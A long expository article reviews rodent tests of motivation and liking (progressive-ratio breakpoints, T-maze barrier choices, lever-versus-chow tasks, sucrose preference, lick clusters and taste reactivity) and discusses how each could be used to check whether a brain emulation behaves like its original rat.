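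An animal's past experience also affects its breakpoint. Experiments on rats have found that prior training raised the ratio an animal reached, but its response rate during training and its persistence once rewards stopped did not predict that ratio. Similarly, *Social isolation increases impulsive choice with minor changes on metabolic function* (2025) found that male rats pressed far more than females when each reward took a fixed number of presses, but the sexes had similar breakpoints when that number rose. It also found that rats that lived alone had lower breakpoints than rats that lived in groups.

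A tester may have to retrain an emulation before the test, to rule out a lost memory of the lever. The extra sessions could by themselves raise its breakpoint, so the original animal, or a similar one if the scan destroyed the original, should get the same number. If the emulation is kept alone in a simulated cage, the tester may also need to compare it with a rat housed alone.

### Stopping rules and the slow copy

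It is rarely clear when an animal has given up, so the experimenter needs a rule for ending the session. There is no agreed rule, and the choice of rule can determine the breakpoint.

Suppose a session ends after five minutes without a pellet. A rat presses steadily at 20 presses a minute, about the rate that *Involvement of Peripheral Opioid Receptors in the Realization of Food Motivation* reports for hungry rats that had to press 8 or 16 times per pellet. It can make 100 presses in five minutes, so it can complete a ratio of 95 presses but not one of 118. Its copy wants the food just as much but has a clumsier body and manages only 11 presses a minute. It can make 55 presses in five minutes, enough for a ratio of 50 but not 62. The copy's breakpoint is therefore 50 and the rat's is 95, although neither chose to stop.

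Even the healthy rat only narrowly completes the 95-press ratio. The presses take 285 seconds at its usual rate, so its breakpoint drops to 77 if it spends more than about 15 seconds eating and grooming before it starts again.

A rule that ends the session when the animal stops pressing avoids this error, because the slow copy presses every five or six seconds and would never trigger it. But sessions usually also have a time limit, which can bring the error back. The table gives the highest requirement an animal could complete under several published rules if it pressed steadily on the exponential schedule and never lost interest. These calculated figures leave out time spent eating, and they would be higher for the many rats that press faster than 20 times a minute.

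| When the session ends | Laboratory | Limit at 20 presses a minute | Limit at 11 presses a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes without a pellet | Example above | 95 | 50 |
| 3 minutes without a response, or 45 minutes in all | Hailwood and colleagues | 178 | 95 |
| 5 minutes without a press, or 40 minutes in all | Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues | 145 | 77 |
| 20 minutes without a pellet | Rat study of impulsivity, 2026 | 328 | 219 |
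| 5 minutes without a press, or 4 hours in all | Mouse study of the zona incerta, 2026 | 737 | 492 |
| 60 minutes without completing a requirement | Rat study of cocaine, 2024 | 1,102 | 603 |

The last three rules come from *A ventral hippocampus to nucleus accumbens pathway regulates impulsivity*, *Demonstrating the ability of GABAergic cells in the zona incerta* and *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*. They are much safer for comparing a slow copy with a fast rat. If both would lose interest after completing the 95-press requirement, all three rules give them enough time to reach it, and their scores match. Under the 40-minute limit, the copy would stop at 77, because it needs 41 minutes to make the 450 total presses required to complete 95. Long sessions use few resources on a computer, so an emulation tester could reasonably use a four-hour limit, as long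 as the living animal has the same one.

Time limits affect real experiments too. When Hailwood's rats earned one pellet at a time, 7 of 24 sessions reached the time limit before the rat had paused for three minutes. With three pellets, 14 of 24 did, so the larger reward probably raised the rats' willingness to work by more than their breakpoints show. In *α-Dystrobrevin knockout mice have increased motivation for appetitive reward* (2022), most mice were still responding when the session ended, with or without the gene under study. The experimenters had to raise the step from 4 touches to 16 to measure where the mice stopped.

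A session's time limit can also affect results on a schedule that rises by one press at a time. In *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs* (Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues, 2025), rats on such a schedule earned about 67 pellets on average in 45-minute sessions. An animal that pressed once a second, took two seconds over each pellet and never gave up would earn 71 pellets in a session. If it pressed half as fast, it would earn 50.

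### Pauses, press rates and a second lever

A tester can easily spot the slow copy by recording its running rate as well as its breakpoint. The running rate is the number of presses divided by the time from the first press of a run to the last, which leaves out the pause after each pellet. In the example, it would be 11 presses a minute for the copy and 20 for the rat. The running rate is most informative early in the session, when each pellet requires few presses and the animal is hungriest. A copy that is slow from the start probably has a slow body or a faulty brain-body interface. If it starts at the rat's speed but slows down sooner as the required number of presses rises, a loss of motivation becomes more likely.

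Pauses and the time taken to fetch a pellet help narrow this down. Hailwood's rats took roughly 1.3 to 1.6 seconds to fetch their pellets, about the same after a meal as before one, even though the meal lowered their breakpoints. On the exponential schedule, the average fetching time was 1.6 seconds without raclopride and 2.7 seconds at the higher dose, but the rats varied so much that the difference was not statistically reliable.

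None of these measures is purely motor or purely motivational. Pauses grow as the next pellet requires more presses. But rats working for corn oil also paused longer before starting again than rats working for sugar, perhaps because they were cleaning the oil off their faces. The time per press can also change with the reward. Rickard, Body and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of reinforcer magnitude on performance maintained by progressive-ratio schedules*, gave 15 rats between 6 and 300 microlitres of sugar solution. Larger amounts raised the estimated value of the reward but also lengthened the time per press.

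The dopamine experiments make a slow running rate even harder to interpret. Rats without accumbens dopamine also press slowly, so a copy that presses 11 times a minute may have a clumsy simulated paw or a brain model that leaves out dopamine's effects. Giving the copy a faster paw would help distinguish these explanations. If it still leaves long gaps between presses, the fault is probably in the brain model.

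Waiting is another problem, because a requirement of 95 presses takes more time as well as more effort than one of 50. An animal might quit because it dislikes the work or because it dislikes the wait. Rivera and colleagues added a second lever that reset the requirement to one press, after a delay in which both levers disappeared. A rat that dislikes waiting should reset less often when the delay is longer, while a rat that dislikes pressing should reset early regardless of the delay. With a 10-second delay, their rats earned 328 pellets a session. With a 60-second delay, they worked longer before each reset and earned 210.

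The second lever lets the tester observe many small decisions to quit in each session, instead of the single one in the ordinary test. Rats with high breakpoints on the ordinary schedule also tended to work longer between resets (correlations of 0.74 and 0.77), so these decisions reflect something stable about each animal.

The rats also consistently reset too late. An animal pressing once a second would get the most pellets by resetting after 6 pellets with the short delay and after 15 with the long one. Rivera and colleagues calculated the best reset point for each rat's own pressing speed, and the rats pressed past it in 85 of 87 sessions. A program trained only to collect as many pellets as possible should learn to reset at the best point, so a copy that reset too late by the same amount as its original would be more convincing than one that did the task perfectly.

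Some of this persistence may have little to do with the value of the food. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* (2024) fitted several learning models to the behavior of mice on the exponential schedule, and the best one included a tendency to repeat recent actions. This habit-like tendency could bring a copy to the right breakpoint even if the copy cared less about the pellet than the original does. A simple check would be to feed the copy before the session, or make the pellet bigger, and see whether its breakpoint changes as the original's does.

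### Copies that never tire or fill up

A copy without fatigue or fullness might still stop pressing because the wait for the next pellet had become too long. If nothing in the model makes it stop, its score will depend on the stopping rule and won't measure its motivation. At 20 presses a minute, such a copy would score 178 in a 45-minute session and 737 in a four-hour one.

With the five-minute rule from the earlier example, the result would be more misleading, because the tireless copy would score 95, the same as the rat. Testing both again with a longer limit would expose the false match, since the rat would eventually give up and the copy would continue.

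Fullness is probably a more important omission than fatigue. In the study that measured press rates, hungry rats that got a pellet for every press began at about 8 presses a minute and had nearly stopped after an hour. When each pellet required 16 presses, rats pressed about 20 times a minute and were still pressing at that rate at the end of the hour. These rats had pressed far more and eaten much less, so fatigue cannot easily explain why the rats with the lighter work nearly stopped. A four-hour session, however, might well tire a rat in ways that one hour does not.

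A steeper schedule can reduce the problem because the rat eats less during the test. Rivera's rats ate about 67 pellets of 45 milligrams each in an ordinary session, or 3 grams of food. A rat that completes the 95-response ratio on the exponential schedule has eaten only 15 pellets, or about 0.7 grams if they are the same size. The exponential schedule is therefore the better choice for a copy without a gut. Testing such a copy after a meal would still require someone to turn down its hunger signal by hand, which has the same drawback as faking hunger in the fly model.

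Another option is a reward that does not fill the animal. *Brain stimulation reward supports discriminability and stable responding in progressive ratio tasks* (2024) proposes rewarding rats with electrical stimulation of the brain, because fullness may distort breakpoints measured with food. A tester could do the same to a copy by activating the matching neurons. This would show whether the copy works as hard for reward as the original did, without needing a simulated tongue or stomach. It would not show whether signals from sugar reach those neurons. The fly model that learned from dopamine failed at that step, as it did not respond to sugar.

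## Effort-based choice

A breakpoint is the point at which an animal stops working for a reward, but a slow animal and an unwilling one can stop at the same point. Effort-based choice tests add an easier option, usually plainer food or less of it, and record which option the animal takes. John Salamone and his colleagues developed the two main versions in the early 1990s to find out why rats with low dopamine stop working for food. The results come from living rats and mice, so any conclusions about brain emulations are inferences.

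### A lever with free chow

In the lever version, a hungry rat can press five times for a high-carbohydrate pellet or eat ordinary laboratory chow from the floor of the chamber. Rats prefer the pellets. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) reports that trained rats get most of their food by pressing and eat only a little chow. Low to moderate doses of drugs that block dopamine receptors, such as haloperidol, change this. After 0.1 milligrams of haloperidol per kilogram of body weight, rats press much less and eat much more chow. Experimenters got the same shift by injecting haloperidol into the nucleus accumbens, and by destroying the dopamine fibres there.

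Tetrabenazine, which stops neurons from storing dopamine for release, also makes rats press the lever less and eat more chow. *The Novel Atypical Dopamine Uptake Inhibitor (S)-CE-123 Partially Reverses the Effort-Related Effects* reports this shift in eight rats given 1 mg/kg. Adding 24 mg/kg of (S)-CE-123, which slows the removal of dopamine, partly restored lever pressing and reduced chow eating. The antidepressant bupropion, which slows the removal of both dopamine and noradrenaline, also reverses the shift. Fluoxetine and citalopram, which act on serotonin, and desipramine, which acts on noradrenaline, do not, so a lack of dopamine is the likely cause.

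Animals that press less do not always eat more chow. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants*, haloperidol reduced rats' pressing without increasing how much chow they ate, while tetrabenazine reduced pressing and increased chow intake. *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task* found the same effect of haloperidol in mice but no effect of tetrabenazine. An animal that presses less but eats the same amount of chow has probably not lost its appetite. But it may only be sluggish, so the result is weaker evidence that it chose the food that takes less effort.

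Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012), in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, combined the free chow with a progressive-ratio schedule. Their 32 rats pressed once for each of the first 15 pellets, twice for each of the next 15, and so on. The lever stopped working if a rat went two minutes without completing a requirement. Haloperidol at 0.1 mg/kg lowered both the number of presses and the highest requirement reached, but did not reduce chow intake. At 2 mg/kg, MSX-3, which blocks a type of adenosine receptor that works against dopamine, made rats press more and eat less chow.

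Rats differ greatly in how long they keep pressing on this schedule, and Salamone and colleagues report that the differences are very stable over time. That makes the test promising for comparing a copy with one particular rat. But the number of presses required rises slowly. A rat that reaches the ten-press requirement has already earned 135 pellets, or about 6 grams of food, so a copy without a gut would have a large advantage.

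### A barrier in front of the larger reward

In the maze version, a rat runs up the stem of a T and turns into one of two arms. One arm holds four 45-milligram pellets behind a barrier 44 centimetres high, and the other holds two pellets with no barrier. Healthy rats usually climb the barrier to get the four pellets.

Salamone and colleagues (1994), in *Anhedonia or Anergia*, found that rats chose the four-pellet arm less often after 0.1 mg/kg of haloperidol or after a toxin had depleted the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens. The depleted rats had only 20–24% as much dopamine there as untreated rats, according to Morita and Kato (2018) in *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices*. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine depletions alter relative response allocation* (Cousins and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar experiment in which the preference for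 the easy arm lasted through three weeks of testing.

Brain damage can greatly shift rats' choices toward the easier arm. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, every rat chose the harder arm on more than 75% of trials before surgery. Afterwards, four groups with brain lesions began at under 20% on average, while sham-operated rats stayed above 50%. Salamone and colleagues list the frontal cortex, the amygdala and the ventral pallidum among the regions that influence these choices. An emulation that keeps taking the easy arm could therefore have a fault in any of several regions, and the choice alone would not show which.

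Effort discounting extends the test by varying the amount of work. Bardgett, Depenbrock and colleagues, in *Dopamine Modulates Effort-Based Decision Making in Rats*, offered rats eight pellets behind progressively higher barriers or two pellets with no barrier. Blocking either of the two main families of dopamine receptors made the rats favour the two pellets. In a version with levers, Stan Floresco's group let rats press once for two pellets or up to 20 times for four. The results form a curve showing how quickly a reward loses its appeal as the work increases. Two animals that make the same choice at one barrier height may have very different curves, so a copy should match the original animal's whole curve.

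### What each control rules out

A rat might take the easy option because it has forgotten which arm holds more food, cannot climb, has come to prefer chow, or is not hungry. Experimenters have a control for each explanation.

Removing the barrier tests whether rats remember which arm holds the larger reward. In the 1994 experiments, neither haloperidol nor dopamine depletion changed which arm rats chose when both arms were open, so the rats still remembered where the larger reward was, could tell four pellets from two, and preferred four.

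Leaving the easy arm empty tests whether an animal can still climb. Cousins and colleagues trained a separate group of rats that could get food only by crossing the barrier. Dopamine depletion slightly reduced how often these rats chose that arm, and they recovered by the second week. They climbed significantly more often than depleted rats that could get two pellets without climbing. So depletion did not make rats unable to climb or limit them to a few climbs. Salamone and colleagues describe a related experiment on mice, in which haloperidol did not affect choice when both arms had a barrier.

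A free-feeding test, with both foods available and no lever, shows whether the animal's tastes have changed. *Effort-related motivational effects of the VMAT-2 inhibitor* found that tetrabenazine did not change how much rats ate in such a test or which food they preferred. Another experiment replaced the pellets and chow with strong and weak sugar solutions. Tetrabenazine made the rats press less for the strong solution and drink more of the weak one. They still preferred the strong solution when they didn't have to press for it, and their facial reactions to sugar stayed the same. The drug had therefore reduced their willingness to work for the better food without changing the appeal of either food.

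When Randall and colleagues reduced rats' hunger by feeding them beforehand, the rats pressed the lever less and also ate less chow. An appetite-suppressing drug had the same effect in another 16 rats. Haloperidol reduced pressing but not chow intake, so it probably did not act by making the rats less hungry.

Experimenters train separate groups of rats for these controls because experience with one arrangement can affect behaviour in another. A copy would avoid this problem, since it could start every arrangement from the same saved state, but it would still have to learn that an arm that used to hold two pellets is now empty. A copy without plasticity could not learn this, so it could take the empty-arm test only if the rat had learned that arrangement before the scan.

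### The slow copy and the weak copy

A choice test avoids much of the problem that speed causes for the breakpoint. A slow copy can take as long as it needs in the maze, because the tester scores only which way it turns. Speed and choice can also change independently in living rats. Morita and Kato note that after dopamine depletion, rats took longer to leave the start of the maze whether or not there was a barrier. The rats still preferred the easy arm after this slowness passed.

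The lever version gives less protection. At 20 presses a minute, a rat needs 15 seconds to earn a pellet. The slow copy in the earlier breakpoint example pressed 11 times a minute and would need 27 seconds. If the copy can chew normally, it can get chow as quickly as the original does. The copy might therefore eat more chow because its slow paw makes pellets take longer to earn, even though it values both foods exactly as the original does.

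Weakness is a harder problem. The copy's simulated legs may be too weak, or its body too heavy, so that climbing takes more effort than it did for the rat. The table shows what a copy with a single fault would probably choose. The first row is based on results from animals with reduced dopamine activity, and the other rows are based on reasoning.

| Fault in the copy | Four pellets behind a barrier, two in the open arm | No barrier | Four pellets behind a barrier, open arm empty | Barriers in both arms |
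|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less willing to work | Takes two | Takes four | Climbs | Takes four |
| Climbing is harder for its body | Takes two | Takes four | Climbs | Takes four |
| Cannot climb at all | Takes two | Takes four | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |
| Has forgotten the arms | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Values two pellets as much as four | Takes two | Either | Climbs | Either |

The controls show whether a copy cannot climb, has forgotten the maze or no longer cares about the larger reward. They cannot show whether a copy is less willing to work or the same work is harder for it, because it would make the same choices in all four arrangements either way.

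Physical condition may affect how hard living animals work too. *Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats* reports that exercise made rats more industrious on tasks that included a maze with a climbing barrier. Exercise could have strengthened their muscles, changed their brains or both, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as the weak copy's.

### Matching effort in a simulated body

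There seems to be no established method for making a task as hard for a simulated animal as for the original. Matching the mechanical work captures very little of what effort means to a rat. Lifting a 350-gram rat by 44 centimetres takes about 1.5 joules. Pressing a lever with a force of 0.2 newtons over, say, 5 millimetres takes about 0.001 joules. By this measure, one climb equals 1,500 presses, more than many rats make in a whole session.

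Energy cannot explain the rats' choices either. Two extra pellets contain roughly 1,300 joules, assuming a typical energy content for rodent food. Even if a rat's muscles burn several times the 1.5 joules needed to lift its body, a rat that considered only energy would always climb. Something else must put rats off, such as strain, time, the risk of a fall or the way their brains value the reward beyond the barrier.

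A tester should therefore match strain as well as work. Each movement should use about the same share of the copy's maximum strength as it did of the rat's, and the copy should tire at a similar rate. The brain-body interface also has to carry signals of strain and fatigue to the brain. Otherwise, a 44-centimetre climb may feel the same to the copy as a walk along the floor.

Before scanning the original rat, experimenters could record the highest barrier it can cross when very hungry and with no other food available, how often it slips, and how much it slows over repeated climbs. They could then adjust the copy's simulated muscles to match these measurements, not the rat's choices, and leave the body unchanged during the choice test. Climbing speed is a poor guide for setting strength, since an unwilling rat may climb slowly even if it is strong. The highest barrier it can cross is a better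 guide, though even that depends on the rat trying its hardest.

The feel of the barrier can also affect the choice. *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* (2026) put a flat surface with the barrier's texture in the easy arm, because chemotherapy can damage nerves and might make rats avoid that texture. Tests of an emulation whose simulated paws send the wrong touch signals need the same precaution.

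Testing a second kind of effort would help distinguish physical weakness from low motivation. If the copy avoids barriers that the original climbed but presses a lever as many times as the original did, a fault in its simulated legs is more likely than a general loss of motivation. If it gives up early on both tasks, which use different movements, low motivation is the better explanation. The tester could also make climbing easier by strengthening the legs or reducing the simulated gravity. If the copy still chose the two pellets when climbing took almost no effort, physical weakness would be an unlikely explanation.

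Raising the copy's dopamine would be less informative. Drugs that raise dopamine reverse the effect of tetrabenazine, but several also make untreated rats work harder in the progressive-ratio version with chow. They might also increase the effort of a copy whose only fault is a weak body, so a recovery would not show that a lack of dopamine was the original problem.

### Effort, waiting and competing rewards

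As with the breakpoint, an animal that appears to dislike effort may instead dislike waiting. *Refining the study of decision-making in animals* (2023) therefore proposes a touchscreen task in which the effort comes from rearing up rather than from many presses. Floresco's group had already separated the effects of delay from those of effort, and found that flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, still made rats favour the easier lever.

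Human evidence also suggests that aversion to effort and aversion to delay are distinct. In *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making in humans* (2024), haloperidol made people less willing to exert physical effort for money but weakened the effect of delay on their choices. People who strongly disliked effort were not reliably more averse to delay. An emulation could therefore match the original animal's tolerance of effort but not of delay, and a test that combines the two could hide the mismatch.

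Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Effort, timing and choice* that small changes to the lever task can reverse a drug's effect. In the standard task, amphetamine reduced rats' pressing, and GBR-12909, which slows the removal of dopamine, had no effect. The team then raised the requirement from five presses to eight, added a 30-second wait before each trial and signaled its end with a light. Both drugs increased pressing in this version.

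Part of the increase came from timing. Rats began to press before the light came on, and GBR-12909 increased this early pressing from as early as 18 seconds before the light. The rats then responded faster when the trial began and completed more trials in the session. Almeida-Correa and colleagues concluded that the drug had changed when the rats made an effort, rather than generally increasing how much effort they made. A copy with a faulty sense of time could therefore earn fewer pellets than its original while being just as willing to work.

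Without the competing chow, GBR-12909 no longer increased responding in the mouse version, though haloperidol still reduced it. The score therefore reflects the conflict between the two foods as well as effort. Tetrabenazine at 1.5 mg/kg removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' nucleus accumbens, whereas mice still had substantial amounts after 10 mg/kg. This difference probably explains why the drug often has little effect on mice, and it means that a mouse emulation needs mouse data as its standard.

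*Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice* describes a task that avoids the competition between two foods. A tone signals the size of the reward at the far end of a corridor, and the rat either runs to get it or forgoes it. The experimenters used four reward sizes, including none, and three levels of effort, set by the number of barriers. The rats' decisions depended on both reward and effort. With an emulated rat, the tester could compare acceptance rates across all 12 combinations, although more barriers would still add time as well as effort.

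Morita and Kato raise a more basic doubt about what the maze measures. Their computer model reproduces much of the effect of dopamine depletion without including effort. In the model, the barrier is just one extra step on the way to the food. The model learns the value of each step from the value of the next, and all learned values fade by 1% at every moment. Dopamine depletion cuts the learning from each experience to a quarter of normal, so the values fade faster than learning can restore them.

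A simplified version of the argument shows why this affects only some choices. Suppose each step keeps a fraction f of the value of what follows it, and count four pellets as 1 and two as 0.5. The choices are then:

- with a barrier: f² for four pellets against 0.5f for two
- without a barrier: f against 0.5f
- with the easy arm empty: f² against 0

With a barrier, the model prefers the two pellets once f drops below 0.5. In the other arrangements, it always prefers the four. Salamone and Cousins found the same pattern in rats.

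The basic model predicted that rats would keep making more wrong turns when the easy arm was empty, but real rats recovered. To reproduce the recovery, Morita and Kato had to assume that the signal for a received reward gradually doubled after the depletion. They based this assumption on recordings from rats in other experiments, in which the toxin had gone into different parts of the dopamine system, so the explanation is possible but not established. Still, it shows that an animal can turn away from a barrier because it has lost the learned value of the food behind it, even if it does not mind the climb.

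An emulation might choose the barrier less often than the original animal did because of a fault in learning or memory. The order of its choices might reveal such a fault. If the copy starts by choosing the barrier as often as the original did and drifts towards the easy arm over dozens of trials, its learned values may be fading. If it avoids the barrier from the first trial, either the scan lost those values or the copy finds the climb less worthwhile. Retraining the copy, by letting it sample both arms until its choices settle, might then help tell these two explanations apart. A return to the original's preference would suggest lost memory, but a copy that cannot retain what it learns would drift away again.

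## Sucrose preference, licking patterns and taste reactions

Levers, mazes and barriers require physical effort, so a weak animal can seem to have lost interest in the reward. Tests of liking require much less effort. The animal drinks from a bottle within easy reach, or an experimenter runs a few drops of solution into its mouth and films its reaction.

### Two bottles and a percentage

In the sucrose preference test, an animal has a bottle of water and a bottle of weak sugar solution, usually 1–2% sucrose. Its score is the share of its drinking that comes from the sugar bottle:

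sucrose preference = sucrose solution drunk / (sucrose solution drunk + water drunk)

A rat that drinks 9 ml of sugar solution and 3 ml of water scores 9/12, or 75%. If its copy licks more slowly and drinks half as much from each bottle, it takes 4.5 ml and 1.5 ml and still scores 75%. A copy that cannot taste sweetness has no reason, at least at first, to favour either bottle, so it might drink 6 ml from each and score 50%. The percentage is therefore useful for detecting a lost sense of sweetness, because a general change in drinking does not affect it.

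The sucrose preference score works less well when the preference is very strong. *Altered dopaminergic firing pattern and novelty response underlie ADHD-like behavior* describes mutant mice that drank as much as normal mice when both bottles held water, but 36% less sugar solution. Both groups had a preference of about 97%. If sugar drinking falls by 36% and water drinking stays the same, a score of 97% drops only to about 95%, which is easy to miss. A tester should compare the two volumes as well as the percentage.

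Healthy animals also get similar scores. In *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) gave 25 mice a 12-hour test and found an average preference of 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A copy that scored 90% would match most of these mice, so its score would be little help in identifying which mouse it came from.

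### Anhedonia and the case against the test

The test became popular in depression research. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* traces it to Katz's observation in the 1980s that chronically stressed rats drank less sweet solution than unstressed rats. Willner and colleagues added the water bottle and interpreted a lower preference for the sweet solution as anhedonia, a loss of pleasure. Laboratories now routinely use the test to check whether stress has produced something like depression and whether a drug has relieved it.

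*Reliability of sucrose preference testing* (Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski, 2024) pooled 132 studies of chronically stressed rats that had gone without food or water for no more than six hours before the test. Stressed rats consumed less of the sweet solution, by 1.44 standard deviations on average, but the results varied greatly between experiments. The effect was less than half as large when the sweetener was saccharin, which has no calories. When the team added studies with longer fasts, each hour without food or water increased the apparent effect of stress by 0.03 standard deviations, so five hours added slightly more than an extra week of stress did (0.13).

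The pattern of results also suggested that small studies with disappointing findings had gone unpublished. Berrio and colleagues call the test "unreliable as a proxy measure of anhedonia" unless experimenters control for hunger, body weight and other influences on drinking. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* also reports poor reproducibility, but attributes some of this to the stress procedure.

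Some of these criticisms matter less for an emulation, because the tester needs to know whether the copy drinks like its original, not whether either is depressed. But current models leave out hunger, thirst and body weight. If experimenters fast the original before the test, its score will partly reflect needs that the copy does not have. Testing both without a fast would be fairer.

### Learning which bottle is sweet

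Verharen and colleagues found another problem by recording every lick. They divided each mouse's drinking into visits to a bottle, separated by pauses of at least five seconds. A mouse can prefer sugar by visiting that bottle more often or by licking more on each visit. If a share c of its visits go to the sugar bottle, and it makes r times as many licks per visit there, then

preference = cr / (cr + 1 − c)

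A mouse that makes 75% of its visits to the sugar bottle, and takes three times as many licks per visit there as at the other bottle, has a sucrose preference score of 90%. A mouse that makes 90% of its visits to the sugar bottle, but takes the same number of licks per visit at both, gets the same score. A copy could therefore match its original's score while drinking quite differently.

The mice shifted towards the sugar bottle over the 12 hours, which suggests that they were learning where it was. Verharen and colleagues fitted 13 models to the sequence of visits. In the best one, each visit updates the mouse's estimate of that bottle's value, and longer visits change the estimate more. The model then chooses between the bottles according to the difference in their estimated values:

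probability of choosing sugar = 1 / (1 + e^(V_water − V_sugar))

The probability of choosing sugar is 50% when the values are equal and 88% when sugar's value is higher by 2. A mouse that learns slowly stays near 50% for a long time, however much it likes sugar.

In simulations based on the 25 mice, how much a mouse valued sugar over water explained only 8.3% of the differences in its choices after two hours, and 38.7% after 12. Many laboratories swap the bottles during the test to stop a preference for one side of the cage from distorting the score. In the simulations, repeated swaps forced the mice to relearn where the sugar was, and the value of sugar never explained more than 9.9%. Verharen and colleagues therefore recommend long sessions without swaps, whereas Berrio and colleagues criticise studies for not swapping. With an emulation, the tester can control for side preference without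 swapping by starting two runs from the same saved state, with the sugar on the left in one and on the right in the other.

Stress experiments show that the preference percentage can mislead. Four weeks of mild stress lowered the preference of both male and female mice. In the model's estimates, males valued sugar less after the stress. Females showed no such change, and their preference most likely fell because they drank less and so learned less about the bottles. After four hours of restraint, the males' preference stayed the same, but only because two changes cancelled out in the model's estimates: they valued sugar more and learned more slowly. Errors in an emulation could cancel out in the same way, so that its preference matches the original animal's.

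The timing of a drop in sucrose preference can help distinguish a loss of liking from impaired learning. Verharen and colleagues used light to silence neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five mice during a one-hour test. Silencing them in the first 20 minutes reduced the mice's preference for sucrose, but silencing them in the middle 20 minutes, after the mice had learned which bottle was sweet, did not. According to the model, a loss of liking would have reduced the preference in both periods, so the silencing probably impaired learning.

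A copy with no plasticity might still pass. If it visited both bottles equally often but licked three times as long per visit at the sugar, it would score 75%, the same as the rat in the first example.

### Licks and clusters

The number of licks per visit is a simple form of lick-cluster analysis. A rat licks about eight times a second, in clusters separated by pauses. The average number of licks in a cluster tracks liking more closely than the total number of licks does. *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning* notes that mice and rats lick most at intermediate sugar concentrations, while their clusters keep growing as the solution gets sweeter.

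Cluster size can reveal a change that the two-bottle score misses. In *Behavioural abnormalities in a novel mouse model for Silver Russell Syndrome*, mice with extra copies of a growth gene preferred 8% sucrose to water as strongly as their normal littermates did, but they licked in smaller clusters. A normal cluster size is also informative. *Calorie seeking, but not hedonic response, contributes to hyperphagia* examined mice with a version of Prader–Willi syndrome, which causes overeating in people. Their clusters were normal in size, so the experimenters looked to calorie seeking, rather than greater enjoyment, to explain the overeating.

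The same study measured the time between licks, which reflects posture and motor control, to check that a physical problem had not distorted the clusters. This check matters even more for an emulation. According to *Changes in Palatability Processing across the Estrous Cycle*, experimenters usually start a new cluster when a pause lasts at least twice the normal gap between licks. At eight licks a second, the gap is 125 milliseconds, so the threshold could be as low as 250 milliseconds. An emulation with poor tongue control that managed only four licks a second would reach that threshold after every lick. Each of its clusters would then contain one lick, and it would seem to dislike sugar. The tester should set the threshold from the emulation's own licking speed, or use a much longer one. Verharen and colleagues tried thresholds from half a second to 10 seconds and got the same results.

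Cluster size is an imperfect measure of liking even in healthy animals. Across Verharen's mice, the ratio of licks per visit at the two bottles accounted for only 26% of the variation in how much they valued sugar. The ratio can also fall because an animal licks more per visit at the water bottle, which was the main cause in female mice after restraint. Cluster size also depends on conditions outside the test. It changes over a female rat's reproductive cycle because oestrogen acts in the hypothalamus, so a copy without hormones would stay at one point in the cycle. *Handling method alters the hedonic value of reward in laboratory mice* found that picking mice up by the tail, instead of in a tunnel, makes sugar less rewarding. A simulated mouse isn't picked up at all, so the original should at least have been handled gently.

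### Scoring a rat's reactions to taste

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren published the taste reactivity test in 1978. Grill (2014) recalls in *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren* that he wanted to study rats with such extensive brain damage that they would not approach food. He and Norgren delivered small amounts of solution through a tube in the rat's mouth, so the rat did not have to find, choose or work for anything. They then analysed video of its face and paws frame by frame.

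Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically along the midline, push it out sideways and lick its paws. Bitter quinine makes it gape, rub its chin on the floor, shake its head and flail its forelimbs. Some other responses, such as letting the solution drip out, count as neutral. Human babies react to sweet and bitter tastes with distinct facial expressions on the day they are born.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) ran 1 ml of solution into each rat's mouth over one minute and filmed the rat through a mirror under a transparent floor. Each gape, chin rub or sideways tongue movement scored one point. Rhythmic tongue movements scored one point for every two seconds or part of two seconds, and paw licking scored one for every five seconds or part of five. These time bins kept the most frequent movements from outweighing the rest. A rat that made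 rhythmic tongue movements for seven seconds, pushed its tongue out sideways twice and licked its paws for 12 seconds would get 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 points for liking.

Taste reactions can also show why an animal avoids a food. Grill describes a 1983 experiment in which he and his colleagues gave rats a new sugary taste, followed by lithium chloride, which causes nausea; lactose, which upsets the lower gut; or a foot shock. All three groups then avoided the sugar about equally in a two-bottle test, but only the rats that had been nauseous gaped at it. The others still reacted as if it tasted good, so they were presumably treating it as dangerous. A copy and its original could therefore have the same low preference for sugar, one because it disliked the taste and the other because it feared the consequences.

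### Rats without a forebrain

Grill and Norgren then tested decerebrate rats, in which a surgical cut had separated the brainstem from the forebrain, so the nucleus accumbens, ventral pallidum and hypothalamus could no longer influence their facial movements. Ten such rats in Grill and Norgren's *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* lay immobile and did nothing spontaneously except groom. Yet their reactions to taste were very similar to those of intact rats. Human infants born without most of the forebrain also make the usual facial expressions in response to sweet tastes, according to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*.

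The main limit of taste reactivity as a test of an emulation is that a copy with an accurate brainstem could lick its lips at sugar and gape at quinine even if its forebrain produced only noise. Normal reactions to these tastes are therefore very weak evidence that the emulation has accurately copied the circuits that make a rat cross a cage for food.

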